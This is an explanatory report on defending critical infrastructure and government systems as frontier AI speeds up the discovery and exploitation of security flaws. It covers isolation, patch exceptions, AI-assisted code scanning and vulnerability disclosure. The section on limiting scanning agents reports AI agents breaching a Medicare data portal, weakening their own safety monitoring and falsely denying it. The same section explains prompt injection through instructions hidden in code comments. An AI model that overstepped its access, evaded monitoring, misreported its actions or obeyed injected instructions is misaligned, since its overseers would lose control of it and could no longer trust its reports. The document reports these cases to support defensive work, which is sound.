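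Models' ability to plan attacks is more uneven. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to piece together attacks, in 2,520 attempts. Sabin reports that three models Frenos considered frontier produced a successful plan about 90% of the time, while three others in that category did so between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. The spread is hard to interpret because Frenos didn't name the models, and turning a plan into a working attack would still take more work.

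Real attackers have mostly used easier methods. An intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude extensively in January 2026, and the model guided the attack towards the control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claw Times reports that the industrial security firm Dragos found the attempt on the gateway to those systems failed. That summer, suspected Iran-linked hackers reached water and sewage utilities in 12 US states, changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their equipment. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or had sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (2026).

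Forescout points out that attackers didn't need sophisticated exploits in the recent attacks on US water plants, because the controllers were on the internet. Attackers can often operate a controller with the same commands the plant's own engineers use, and a patch doesn't stop that. For the water plant, which can't install the patch, cutting off access to the controller may therefore do more good than patching would.

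### What governments advise

New Zealand's NCSC published *Frontier AI*, its guidance for network defenders, on 18 June 2026. The guidance tells organisations to assume that intruders will get in. It calls reducing internet exposure one of the most effective measures, and one that is especially important for legacy systems and operational technology. An organisation should list its systems, find out which ones the internet can reach, ask whether each needs to be reachable, and add compensating controls to those that must stay reachable.

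The UK's cyber agency wants organisations to replace unsupported products but also accepts bringing them back into support, according to *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026). The agency's exception to "update by default" for safety-critical systems would plausibly cover the water controller and the scanner but not the mainframe.

US agencies have concentrated on controlling access. In April, CISA (2026) and four other departments and agencies published a guide to applying zero trust to operational technology. Zero trust means checking every user and device each time they request access, even those already on the internal network. In August, CISA, the FBI and others warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against exposed Siemens S7 controllers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026)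 reports.

CISA's alert of 30 November covers tools that let AI models carry out parts of an attack themselves. CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving these tools, including in critical infrastructure. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* stresses CISA's point that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the methods used or the flaws they exploit. If so, the familiar defences still work, but operators have less time to put them in place.

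### What each control stops and leaves open

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing internet exposure | Strangers connecting directly, and mass scans for exposed devices | Intruders already inside, and connections nobody has listed |
| Segmentation: dividing the network into zones with guarded crossings | An intruder moving freely from office computers to equipment | Traffic the crossings have to allow, and mistakes in their rules |
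| One-way link: hardware that lets data out but not in | Commands coming back through that link | Laptops, memory sticks and any second connection |
| Restricted remote access: named people, a second login step, approved sessions | Use of a stolen password alone, and vendor connections left on all year | An approved engineer whose own computer an attacker controls |
| Allow-listing: permitting only listed programs or network addresses | Unknown programs and machines | Misuse of a listed program, or attacks from a listed machine |
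| Monitoring | Nothing by itself, but it shortens an intruder's stay | Quiet or very fast attacks, and hours when nobody reads the alerts |
| Manual operation | A break-in that would otherwise end the service | The break-in itself, and long outages that exhaust staff |

These protections suit the water controller best, because it needs to communicate with few other systems. The utility should first take it off the internet. The scanning company Censys counted 134,000 industrial hosts that are still exposed, according to Ampyx Cyber. Staff can then turn off services the plant doesn't use, such as file transfer and web administration, as Forescout recommends.

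A one-way link can send flow and pressure readings to managers in the office without letting anyone send commands back. Engineers still need a workstation that can reprogram the controller, which makes that machine the most attractive target in the plant. It should run only approved programs and have no email or web access. Unexpected outgoing traffic is worth an alarm, and so are repeated crashes, since Forescout's failed attempts kept crashing the device.

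If all of this fails, staff run the pumps and valves by hand. Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Forty-eight hours isn't enough if an attacker destroys a controller, as Forescout did by accident, and a replacement takes a week to arrive. An already programmed spare kept on site might be the cheapest protection the plant can buy.

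A one-way link won't work for a hospital's CT scanner, because the scanner has to receive patient lists and send images to an archive. The hospital can put the scanner in its own network zone and allow it to contact only the patient-list server, the archive and the manufacturer's service gateway. An intruder who controls the archive could still reach the scanner.

The manufacturer's remote connection needs the most care. The hospital can keep it off except during booked sessions and record what the engineer does in them. If the old workstation can't support a second login step, staff can allow connections only from listed network addresses. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, recommends this fallback.

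The hospital can also use virtual patching, in which a device on the network blocks known attacks before they reach the scanner. Palo Alto Networks markets this as a way to protect equipment without modifying it. It works only if someone has already worked out what the attack looks like, so it offers little protection against a flaw that an attacker's AI model has just found. The manual fallback is to send patients to another scanner. A hospital with only one scanner has to arrange this with neighbouring hospitals in advance.

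The benefits mainframe has no direct internet connection, but the public website passes claims to it. The agency can't cut that path without ending the online service, but it can limit the website's account to a few kinds of transaction and reject any request that doesn't have the expected form. A criminal could still submit a well-formed false claim. For analysts who only need to read the data, the agency can send a nightly copy over a one-way link so they never log in to the mainframe.

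Monitoring may work better here than it used to, at least for now. Ampyx Cyber reports that Google's investigators saw an AI agent test 27 permissions in 23 seconds, which a human user would not do. The UK's cyber agency also considers current attacks noisy and easy to detect, but it expects attackers to get quieter. Because Booz Allen's models moved so fast, alerts have to reach someone who can act within minutes.

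Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* argues that operators should treat segmentation and isolation as primary controls rather than as a backup for patching. Nozomi sells monitoring for OT and IoT networks, but the advice fits all three cases. Staff also need to test these controls, because a firewall rule that someone loosened for a contractor may still be loose months later. For a water plant, the safest place to test is a simulation. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water plant.

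### Rules that allow a delay with a plan

The electricity industry has long had a rule for patches it can't install at once. CIP-007 is one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), from the body that oversees the standards in Texas, sets out the cycle:

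1. At least once every 35 calendar days, the company evaluates newly released security patches to see which apply to its equipment.
2. Within 35 days of finishing that evaluation, it installs each applicable patch, writes a dated mitigation plan, or revises an existing plan.

The plan must state what the company will do about the flaw and by when. The company must follow the plan unless its CIP senior manager (the executive responsible for compliance) or a delegate approves a change.

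If a patch comes out just after one evaluation, a grid company can wait 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to install it or make a plan, about 70 days in total. Attackers needed an average of five days to exploit a flaw in 2023, so the company would be unwise to treat 35 days as its target for any system that can be reached from the internet.

CIP-007 also depends on a patch being available. If a vendor has stopped issuing patches, the company has nothing to evaluate, and this requirement does not prompt it to write a plan. The oldest equipment can therefore look compliant while its flaws accumulate.

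The standards are changing slowly. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, accepted revisions meant mainly to allow virtualisation, which means running several virtual computers on one machine. Several of the revised rules let a company depart from a requirement "per system capability", meaning when its equipment can't meet it. The company can apply this exception itself. FERC (2026) was concerned about that and ordered NERC to develop clear criteria covering oversight, consistency and the alternative protection a company must provide.

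Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the start date. But the formula it quotes, the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, points to 1 July 2028. Grid companies should confirm the date with NERC.

CIP-007 doesn't cover any of the three running cases, but the water plant and the hospital could still copy its best feature, the requirement to record each missed patch in a dated document with someone's name on it.

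The benefits agency has to follow CISA's BOD 26-04 instead. Ampyx Cyber notes that exposure is the only one of the directive's four questions whose answer a system's owner controls. Taking a system off the internet lowers the risk but doesn't always extend the deadline. If a flaw is in the KEV catalog, can be exploited automatically, and gives an attacker total control, the deadline is three days whether or not the system is exposed.

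### Isolate, replace or accept the risk

Isolation is usually the right first step because it is quick, but it costs money every year and leaves some risk. Let R be the cost of replacing a system, k the yearly cost of the controls around the old one, and r the yearly expected loss from attacks that get through anyway. Let n be the yearly running cost and expected loss of the new system. Replacement pays for itself after

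R ÷ (k + r − n) years

Suppose that replacing the water controller costs $400,000, including the shutdown, and that the controls protecting the old one cost $60,000 a year. A successful attack would cost $5 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The new controller would cost $10,000 a year in upkeep and remaining risk. Replacement would therefore save $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four years. If AI tools raise the chance of an attack to 3% a year, the expected loss rises to $150,000 a year and replacement pays for itself in two years.

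These numbers are invented, and the real probabilities are very uncertain, but the formula shows why an old decision to keep a system can become wrong even if the system hasn't changed. Forescout similarly says that "hard to exploit" is becoming a weaker reason to leave a controller's flaw alone.

Accepting the risk without further controls makes sense only where a break-in would do little harm and wouldn't help an intruder reach anything else. A disconnected training scanner might qualify, but none of the three running cases does.

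Whoever signs an exception should be able to stop the service or pay for the replacement, and should be the person who answers for it if patients or customers are harmed. In US federal agencies, a senior manager called the authorising official formally accepts the risk of running a system. That signature can't extend a CISA deadline. Reasonable terms for the three cases might look like this:

| System | Decision | Who signs | Expires | What ends it early |
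|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water controller | Isolate, then patch | Utility's general manager, advised by the plant engineer | At the next planned shutdown, within 12 months | Any new remote connection, or an unplanned shutdown long enough to patch |
| CT scanner | Isolate until the manufacturer's update arrives | Hospital's chief operating officer, advised by clinical engineers | After 90 days | Release of the update, or news that attackers are using the flaw |
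| Benefits mainframe | Isolate, and replace the database in stages | Agency's authorising official | After 12 months | A missed project milestone, or a KEV listing |

Exceptions become permanent mostly because renewing them is easier than fixing the system. The hospital's 90-day exception could run for years if the same manager renews it every quarter. One remedy is to require approval from someone more senior each time, with the chief executive approving the second renewal and the board the third. Another is to refuse renewal unless staff have tested the controls since the last approval and can show the results.

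The mainframe exception should depend on funding for the replacement. An agency that promises to replace a database but has no budget for the work has accepted the risk indefinitely, even if the form gives an end date. The authorising official should ask to see the funded project before signing and list the exception in the annual budget request. The agency also needs a single register of all its exceptions. Ten managers may each have accepted a small risk on systems that share a network, and an intruder who gets into one system can try the other nine.

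## Using frontier models to search one's own systems

Vendors publish advisories about flaws in their products, but nobody publishes them for the code an agency wrote itself, the settings on its cloud accounts, or the link between its website and its mainframe. A scanner that works from public lists won't find flaws there, so the agency has to look for them itself. That used to mean hiring skilled testers for a few weeks and hoping they started in the right place.

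A frontier model makes it much cheaper to search one's own systems for flaws, and staff can repeat the search whenever the code changes. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* (Witts, 2026) quotes Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's NCSC, as saying in June 2026 that the British government was finding flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find".

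### A month of scanning in the UK government

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their public code. GC3, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held the sessions. Staff reported 407 findings, some of which would have let an outsider bypass a login, read private data or run programs on government machines. The organisations have fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

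GC3 started with public code because departments had checked it for secrets and sensitive material before publishing it, so it needed little further review before being sent to an AI company. Attackers can also read public code, which is another reason to search it first.

One flaw was in a repository that supports an important government digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to activity in the repository. GitHub normally restricts the jobs that a stranger's proposed change can start, but this repository also started a job when someone commented on a proposed change, and the restrictions didn't cover comments. The job copied text from the comment into a script and ran it. A stranger could have put code in a comment to run it on the machine handling the job, stolen the access keys stored there, and used them to approve changes or become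 a trusted contributor.

GC3 let each team build its own tools. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, with each later stage testing the findings of the one before. In one case, the model downgraded a finding after identifying a backup mechanism. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results as leads to a model, which looked for ways to combine small flaws into a complete attack. A third department had already audited hundreds of services and turned that work into five sets of reusable instructions so that every team would search the same way.

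The centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model. When tasks were well designed, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well, which matches AISI's research. That helps cities and hospitals that can't get the most restricted models.

### From scope to retest

Suppose the federal benefits agency wants to search the 60 code repositories for its public website for flaws. At every step, the model can do part of the work, but someone at the agency has to make a decision.

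| Step | What the model can do | What staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | List the code and exposed services | Which systems to search, and which to leave alone |
| Isolated environment | Help build a test copy with invented claimants | What the model may read, and which secrets to remove |
| Scan | Read code and settings, and propose flaws | When to stop |
| Reproduction | Write a harmless exploit and run it on the copy | Whether the flaw also exists on the live system |
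| Removal of duplicates | Group reports that share a cause | Whether one repair covers the group |
| Ranking | Draft answers about exposure and control | The deadline, and who has to meet it |
| Repair | Draft a patch | Whether to release it |
| Retest | Rerun the exploit and the ordinary tests | Whether to close the finding |

The search should start with publicly accessible systems. The agency also needs permission from anyone else who owns the code or hosts the service. For instance, a contractor may have written a claims form, and the cloud company may forbid some kinds of testing on its machines.

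The test copy must closely match the live site, or the model will miss mistakes in the settings and report others that exist only in the copy. Staff can export the live settings, remove the passwords and load the rest into the copy. New Zealand's NCSC advises running the model in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and giving its account only the permissions the model needs.

A model may find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next. If a single run has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw, three independent runs have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). Real runs are not fully independent because the model may miss the same kinds of flaw each time, so the true figure is lower. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, and nobody should accept it as proof in a contract or a board paper.

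Reproducing a reported flaw usually takes the most staff time. Suppose the model reports that a claimant can read someone else's letters by changing a number in the web address. A tester creates test accounts for two claimants on the copy, logs in as one and tries to open the other's letter. If it opens, the flaw is real. The tester then has to check whether a filter or other protection on the live site would block the same request.

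An extra AI stage that filters out doubtful findings can save much of this work, but it can also discard real flaws. Suppose a scan produces 600 candidates, of which 60 are real, and staff can check ten a day. Checking all of them takes 60 days. A filter that removes 90% of the false findings and wrongly discards 10% of the real ones leaves 108 candidates, half of them real. Staff finish in 11 days but never see six real flaws. The agency should check a random sample of the discarded findings to estimate how many real flaws the filter is missing.

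Duplicates are common because one mistake can show up in many places. If 30 pages of the benefits site let claimants see each other's records because a shared piece of code never checks who is asking, the 30 findings need only one repair. New Zealand's NCSC recommends repairing the cause and looking for other mistakes of the same kind. Some findings will be in somebody else's software, such as Docslot, and the agency has to report those to the vendor.

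An agency whose code is public should install each repair on the live site before publishing the corrected code, which shows attackers what was wrong. It should also guard the list of unrepaired findings more closely than the code itself, because an intruder who stole the list would not have to search for the flaws.

### What the scans cost and how often they are right

GC3's month of scanning cost £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 for each of its 407 findings. The cost of each useful finding was certainly higher, because the fees leave out wages, and departments already knew about some of the findings and had compensating controls in place.

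Let T be the model fees, N the number of findings, v the cost of checking one, and s the share that turn out to be both real and new. Then

cost per useful flaw = (T + Nv) ÷ sN

T and N come from GC3, and the other values here are invented. If each finding takes three hours to check at £60 an hour, v is £180. If half of the findings are real and new, each real, new flaw costs about £424, of which 85% is wages. A free model would lower that cost only to £360, while halving the checking time would lower it to £244. An agency choosing between a cheaper model and a better way to check findings should usually focus on improving the checking.

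The value of s matters just as much, and GC3 gives no false-positive rate. Elsewhere, outside firms confirmed 90.6% of Anthropic's serious findings, while curl's maintainers accepted 24% of reports. An agency can't assume it will match the first figure. It could check its first 50 findings before paying for more, and use the share it confirms as its value of s.

GC3 doesn't report how many AI-written patches were correct either. It describes AI as promising for repairs but found that people still had to review and prioritise the work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts' warnings that AI-generated code introduces new flaws more than 10% of the time. That figure covers AI-written code in general, and the rate for patches may be higher or lower. But if one patch in ten were faulty and an agency installed 40 without review, the chance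 that all of them were sound would be 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰).

A larger UK trial suggests that departments found the first results worth pursuing. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that Project Dromos found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 government departments and prompted new investment. Dromos may be the second phase that GC3 had planned, which was to include more departments and code that isn't public. It found an average of about 72 flaws per department, compared with 45 per organisation in GC3's month-long trial. The difference could come from better models, a longer search or a looser definition of a flaw.

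### Who can use the strongest models

According to CSIS, the leading US companies at first previewed their most dangerous models only to trusted companies and government bodies. They have also released general models, models built for security work, and defensive tools more widely. Anthropic first limited access to its Project Glasswing partners, then extended it to more security professionals in three tiers. Its Claude Security tool has worked with a generally available model. OpenAI has GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of GPT-5.5, and Google has CodeMender, which finds flaws and tries to fix them.

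Special access matters most when a tester tries to reproduce a flaw. A tester's request for a working exploit looks much like a criminal's, so an ordinary model may refuse both. An AI company that has checked who the tester is can safely allow more. Before signing up, an agency should ask which requests the model will still refuse, and try a few of its own requests on the test copy.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is meant to widen this access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to act through CISA, by directive or guidance. CISA was to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including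 "covered frontier models" where appropriate.

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the government sets using classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which:

- a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies;
- the government can use a qualifying model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners;
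- the developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order offers a rural hospital limited help. It creates no enforceable rights, depends on available funds, and rules out compulsory licensing, so developers can decline to take part. It also directs the White House budget office to assess whether existing grants could support people who develop AI tools for finding flaws, but the hospital would need money to pay someone to run the tools and fix the flaws they find.

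States can fill some of the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August 2026. According to Wiley Rein's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the program is intended to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, both in state systems and in critical infrastructure. A city or water utility in California could therefore benefit without waiting for federal help. New York's financial regulator recommends that the firms it supervises review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster, but it has not proposed a program of its own.

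### The NCSC's ten questions

Officials elsewhere were hearing from organisations that wanted to know whether they should start scanning too. Switzerland's NCSC, in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), mentions a growing number of enquiries from public bodies, businesses and the public. The UK's NCSC answered with ten questions for an organisation to settle before it begins. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarises the guidance, which covers these matters:

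- **Purpose.** What is the organisation trying to achieve, and is AI the best way to achieve it?
- **Capacity.** Can it manage, rank and fix what the model finds?
- **Data.** What could leak, how long will the provider keep it, where is it stored, and which country's laws apply there?
- **Access.** Is the model in a sandbox, what permissions does it have, and can it touch live systems?
- **Checking.** Will both AI and people verify the results?
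- **Foundations.** Does the organisation know what it runs, what that software depends on, and how each part gets patched?

The data questions matter most when the source code is private. Code often contains forgotten passwords, and it shows how a system's defences work. If the provider keeps a copy, intruders have a second place to steal it from. The benefits agency could send the code for its public claims form and keep its fraud-detection code in-house.

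If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the code would never leave them. The AI Security Institute found that such models were some months behind the best closed ones, but GC3 found that task design matters more than the model, so the lag may be a small drawback for the most sensitive code. The agency would also need expensive hardware and would have to trust whoever trained the model.

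The NCSC warns that a scan can leave an organisation worse off if it can't deal with the results. Flaws in code the organisation wrote itself are harder to fix because no vendor will send a patch. Programmers have to write one, and the people who install updates often can't. The city that makes 40 repairs a week could in principle clear 45 findings, GC3's average per organisation, in just over a week. But if the contractor who built its permit site has left and nobody else understands the code, most of those findings could go unfixed for a year.

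### Early access or known flaws first?

Companies that run large networks want the strongest models before attackers get them. Comcast carries about half of US broadband traffic and serves more than 30 million customers. At a June event, the company's Elizabeth Chernow argued that operators must be able to find and fix weaknesses in their networks before attackers can use the same tools (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). She proposed a public framework, based on an Aspen Digital paper that Comcast supported, that would give sector councils and operators a say in who gets access rather than leaving the decision to AI companies alone.

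Ari Schwartz, of the law firm Venable, explained the urgency by telling the panel about a company in Project Glasswing. The company had told him that it had 50 known exploits to deal with across all its software two years earlier, and that Mythos was now finding 40 a day. He said each came with working exploit code. Schwartz didn't name the company, but his account is consistent with what other Glasswing partners have reported.

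CSIS makes the national version of this argument. Most assessments it cites expect China to have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. CSIS therefore wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months. It proposes that:

- Congress require organisations to search for flaws and patch them, or at least give them strong incentives to;
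- Congress fund the work for open-source projects, smaller businesses and local utilities;
- technology companies share some of their defensive tools as open source, and lend experts to those who can't afford them;
- a new federally funded research centre handle data on breaches and help coordinate researchers and patches.

The funding proposal is the most useful of these for a small utility. Requiring a plant to search for flaws would do little good, and possibly some harm, if it has no one to fix them. CSIS also concedes that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings.

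The case for fixing known flaws first is that attackers mostly use them. According to the NCSC, more than 40,000 flaws received CVE identifiers in 2025, while CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws gained about 400 entries, and only around 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them. By that count, about nine in ten exploited flaws were public before attackers used them. An organisation with a public, exploited flaw on its remote-access gateway should fix it before searching for obscure ones.

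Those numbers cover software that organisations buy or download, though, because flaws in code written in-house normally can't enter the KEV catalog. They therefore don't measure how often attackers exploit the kind of flaw GC3 was looking for.

At the same event, Google's Kate Charlet took a position between the two. She argued that defenders can improve a great deal without the most advanced models, partly by moving to cloud services whose providers use AI on their behalf. Google sells such services and would benefit if defenders took her advice, just as Comcast would benefit from early access. But GC3's experience supports her claim about the models.

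Most agencies and operators have limited staff time and must decide what to do first. The benefits agency should meet its three-day deadlines before it scans anything. It can then use a model already available to it to search one exposed service that it built itself, and fix the flaws it finds before searching the next. Comcast, by contrast, has the staff to use a stronger model now, and a flaw in its network could affect millions of people.

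The case for searching one's own systems may be getting stronger. On 1 December the UK's NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A flaw in in-house code posed fairly little risk when an expert needed several weeks to find it, but the risk is much greater if an attacker's model can find it overnight.

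### Limiting what the scanning agent can do

A model that scans a repository and tests its own findings is an AI agent, meaning it carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. With more access, it can find more flaws but also do more damage by mistake.

Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show why this matters. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety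 monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

These incidents don't show how often a scanning agent would go wrong, and an agency's agent would have a narrower job. But OpenAI knows its models better than any customer does, and even it had no satisfying explanation for the monitoring cases. An agency therefore needs barriers that work whatever the agent tries, and shouldn't expect carefully worded instructions to prevent such behaviour.

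Outsiders can also try to steer an agent by putting instructions in the code it reads, for example in a comment on a public repository. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It resembles the GitHub flaw that GC3 found, where an automated job treated a stranger's comment as trusted input and ran it as a program. Giving the scanning agent no passwords and no way to send data out limits the damage a hidden instruction can do.

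The cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have published joint advice on AI agents, which Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) summarises. They recommend starting with small, low-risk tasks, giving the agent as little access as possible, and using temporary credentials. A person remains accountable for whatever the agent does.

For the benefits agency, this means giving the AI agent a read-only copy of the code and a test site with no route to the live network. The agent's credentials should expire when the run ends. The logs should be kept on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, since an agent that misreports its actions could otherwise erase the evidence. Staff should watch the first few runs and be able to cut the connection without having to ask the agent to stop.

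## Reporting flaws to vendors and through the government clearinghouse

When an agency's scan finds a flaw in a product it bought, the agency can protect itself but usually can't fix the product. Suppose the federal benefits agency runs a model on the test copy of its website and finds a second flaw in Docslot, the upload component. The flaw lets any logged-in visitor open other people's documents by changing a number in the upload request. The agency can switch off uploads on its own site that afternoon. But the city and the hospital also run Docslot and don't know about the flaw, and only the vendor can write a patch for everyone.

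The agency has no power over the vendor beyond its contract, so a lot depends on the quality of its report.

### Writing a report the vendor can use

The July 2026 joint guide from CISA and its partners covers how vendors should receive reports, so it is also a good indication of what a well-run vendor will ask for. At a minimum, a vendor might want a summary of the flaw or a proof of concept. An ideal report has a proof of concept cut down to its essentials, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact.

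The guide also says testers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. For Docslot, two test accounts and one invented document are enough. Opening a real claimant's document would prove nothing more and would breach that person's privacy.

The agency's report might contain the following. The last four rows go beyond the guide's examples, but they give the vendor information it would otherwise have to ask for.

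| Part of the report | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Product | Docslot's exact version number and the settings in use |
| Steps | Log in as one test user, upload a file, change the number, receive the other test user's file |
| Proof of concept | A ten-line script that runs against a test server |
| Impact | A logged-in visitor can read every uploaded document but can't alter any |
| Checking | A model found the flaw, and a named employee reproduced it |
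| Signs of attack | None in the past 90 days of logs |
| Workaround | Turning off uploads |
| Next steps | A contact who will answer questions, and a proposed publication date |

Checking reports before sending them matters more now that models produce so many. Curl's maintainers rejected most of the AI-generated reports they had ruled on, and a vendor that receives many unchecked reports from one agency has good reason to give that agency's later reports low priority. Staff should reproduce each flaw before reporting it and combine findings that have the same cause. They should also remove passwords, claimants' data and internal network addresses, since the vendor's inbox may be no safer than the agency's.

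### Finding a private channel

Many vendors publish a file called security.txt on their websites, which gives people and programs the address for security reports. The address may lead to a mailbox, a web form or an outside coordinator. Ordinary customer support is a poor substitute because, according to the joint guide, support staff may overlook a report, undervalue it or disclose it by accident. The agency's contract manager can still press the vendor for a reply, and doesn't need to know the technical details.

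Some vendors will ask the agency to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. The guide tells vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. An agency that signs one might be unable to warn the hospital or ask CISA for help, so it should offer to agree on a publication date instead.

The guide recommends that suppliers of software built only for government run a disclosure programme without publishing the results. If six agencies share a case-management system, the agency that finds a flaw should make sure the supplier tells the other five, because there will be no public advisory.

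Agencies also need a channel for incoming reports, since an outsider may find a flaw in a benefits website before the agency does. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy. It explains that people who can't find the right address for a report may ask around in their own social networks, which spreads word of the flaw. The directive doesn't bind cities or utilities, but they can publish a short policy and a security.txt file at very little cost. The joint guide supplies sample wording for a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

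WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, suggests that its members ask the makers of their control systems how those companies accept and publish reports of flaws. It is much better to find this out before there is a flaw to report.

### The deadline, and a vendor that doesn't answer

The joint guide lets a vendor set its timeline for repair and disclosure as a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation. The usual period is 90 days. The agency should propose a date in its first message, because a vendor that hasn't agreed to one can keep asking for more time.

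If the vendor doesn't reply within the two or three business days that the guide suggests, the agency should try another way to reach the vendor, and after about a week it should go to a coordinator. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and works with the vendor to study the risk and develop a patch or workaround. It aims to publish on the same day as the vendor and the reporter. CISA gives the reporter's name to the vendor unless the reporter objects.

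If the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. CISA may also change the schedule if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the details are already public, or customers need longer to test the patch.

An agency that waits for a silent vendor before asking CISA for help can delay publication of the flaw by a month. If CISA counts the 45 days from its own first attempt to contact the vendor and the agency waits 30 days to ask for help, the earliest publication date is day 75. If the agency asks after a week, the earliest date is day 52.

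Publishing without a patch is a last resort, because it tells attackers about a flaw that customers can't remove. But a long embargo doesn't guarantee safety either, because attackers often start exploiting the flaws they care about before the vendor has a patch. Mandiant said in March 2026 that exploits came an average of seven days before patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That average can only cover flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers already have the Docslot flaw.

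### When to warn other users early

The benefits agency should usually wait before calling the city, because every extra person who knows about a flaw might leak it. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, telling 10 creates about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 50 creates about a 39% chance. Embargoes do break, as the one on the PHP flaws did.

If attackers are already using the flaw, however, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. The agency should then tell the vendor and CISA on the same day and press for an early warning. A leak of the details is also a good reason to do this.

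An early warning should include an action people can take and as little as possible about how the flaw works. For example, the city could act on "Turn off Docslot uploads until the vendor releases an update." Even that gives attackers a hint, and they could use a model to search Docslot's upload code overnight, so the vendor needs to know that the warning is going out. Under its process, CISA can also work more quietly with the vendor to give affected users time to install a fix before publication.

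| Situation | Where the agency reports | What other users hear |
|---|---|---|
| One product, no sign of attack | The vendor's private channel | Nothing until the agreed date |
| The vendor has been silent for a week | CISA or another national coordinator | Nothing yet, unless the details leak |
| The flawed component is inside many products | The vendor and a coordinator together | The coordinator contacts the other vendors |
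| Attackers are using the flaw elsewhere | The vendor and CISA, the same day | A workaround, through CISA or a sector body |
| An intruder has used it against the agency | The vendor, CISA and the usual incident-reporting channel | The same workaround |

### How the government set up Gold Eagle

In this process, people handle one flaw at a time and write to each other at every step. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, is an attempt to do the same work in bulk.

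Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form a clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans what, find and confirm flaws, prioritize repairs, and help distribute patches.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the 30-day deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already taking reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which may explain why a software programme was placed in the Treasury.

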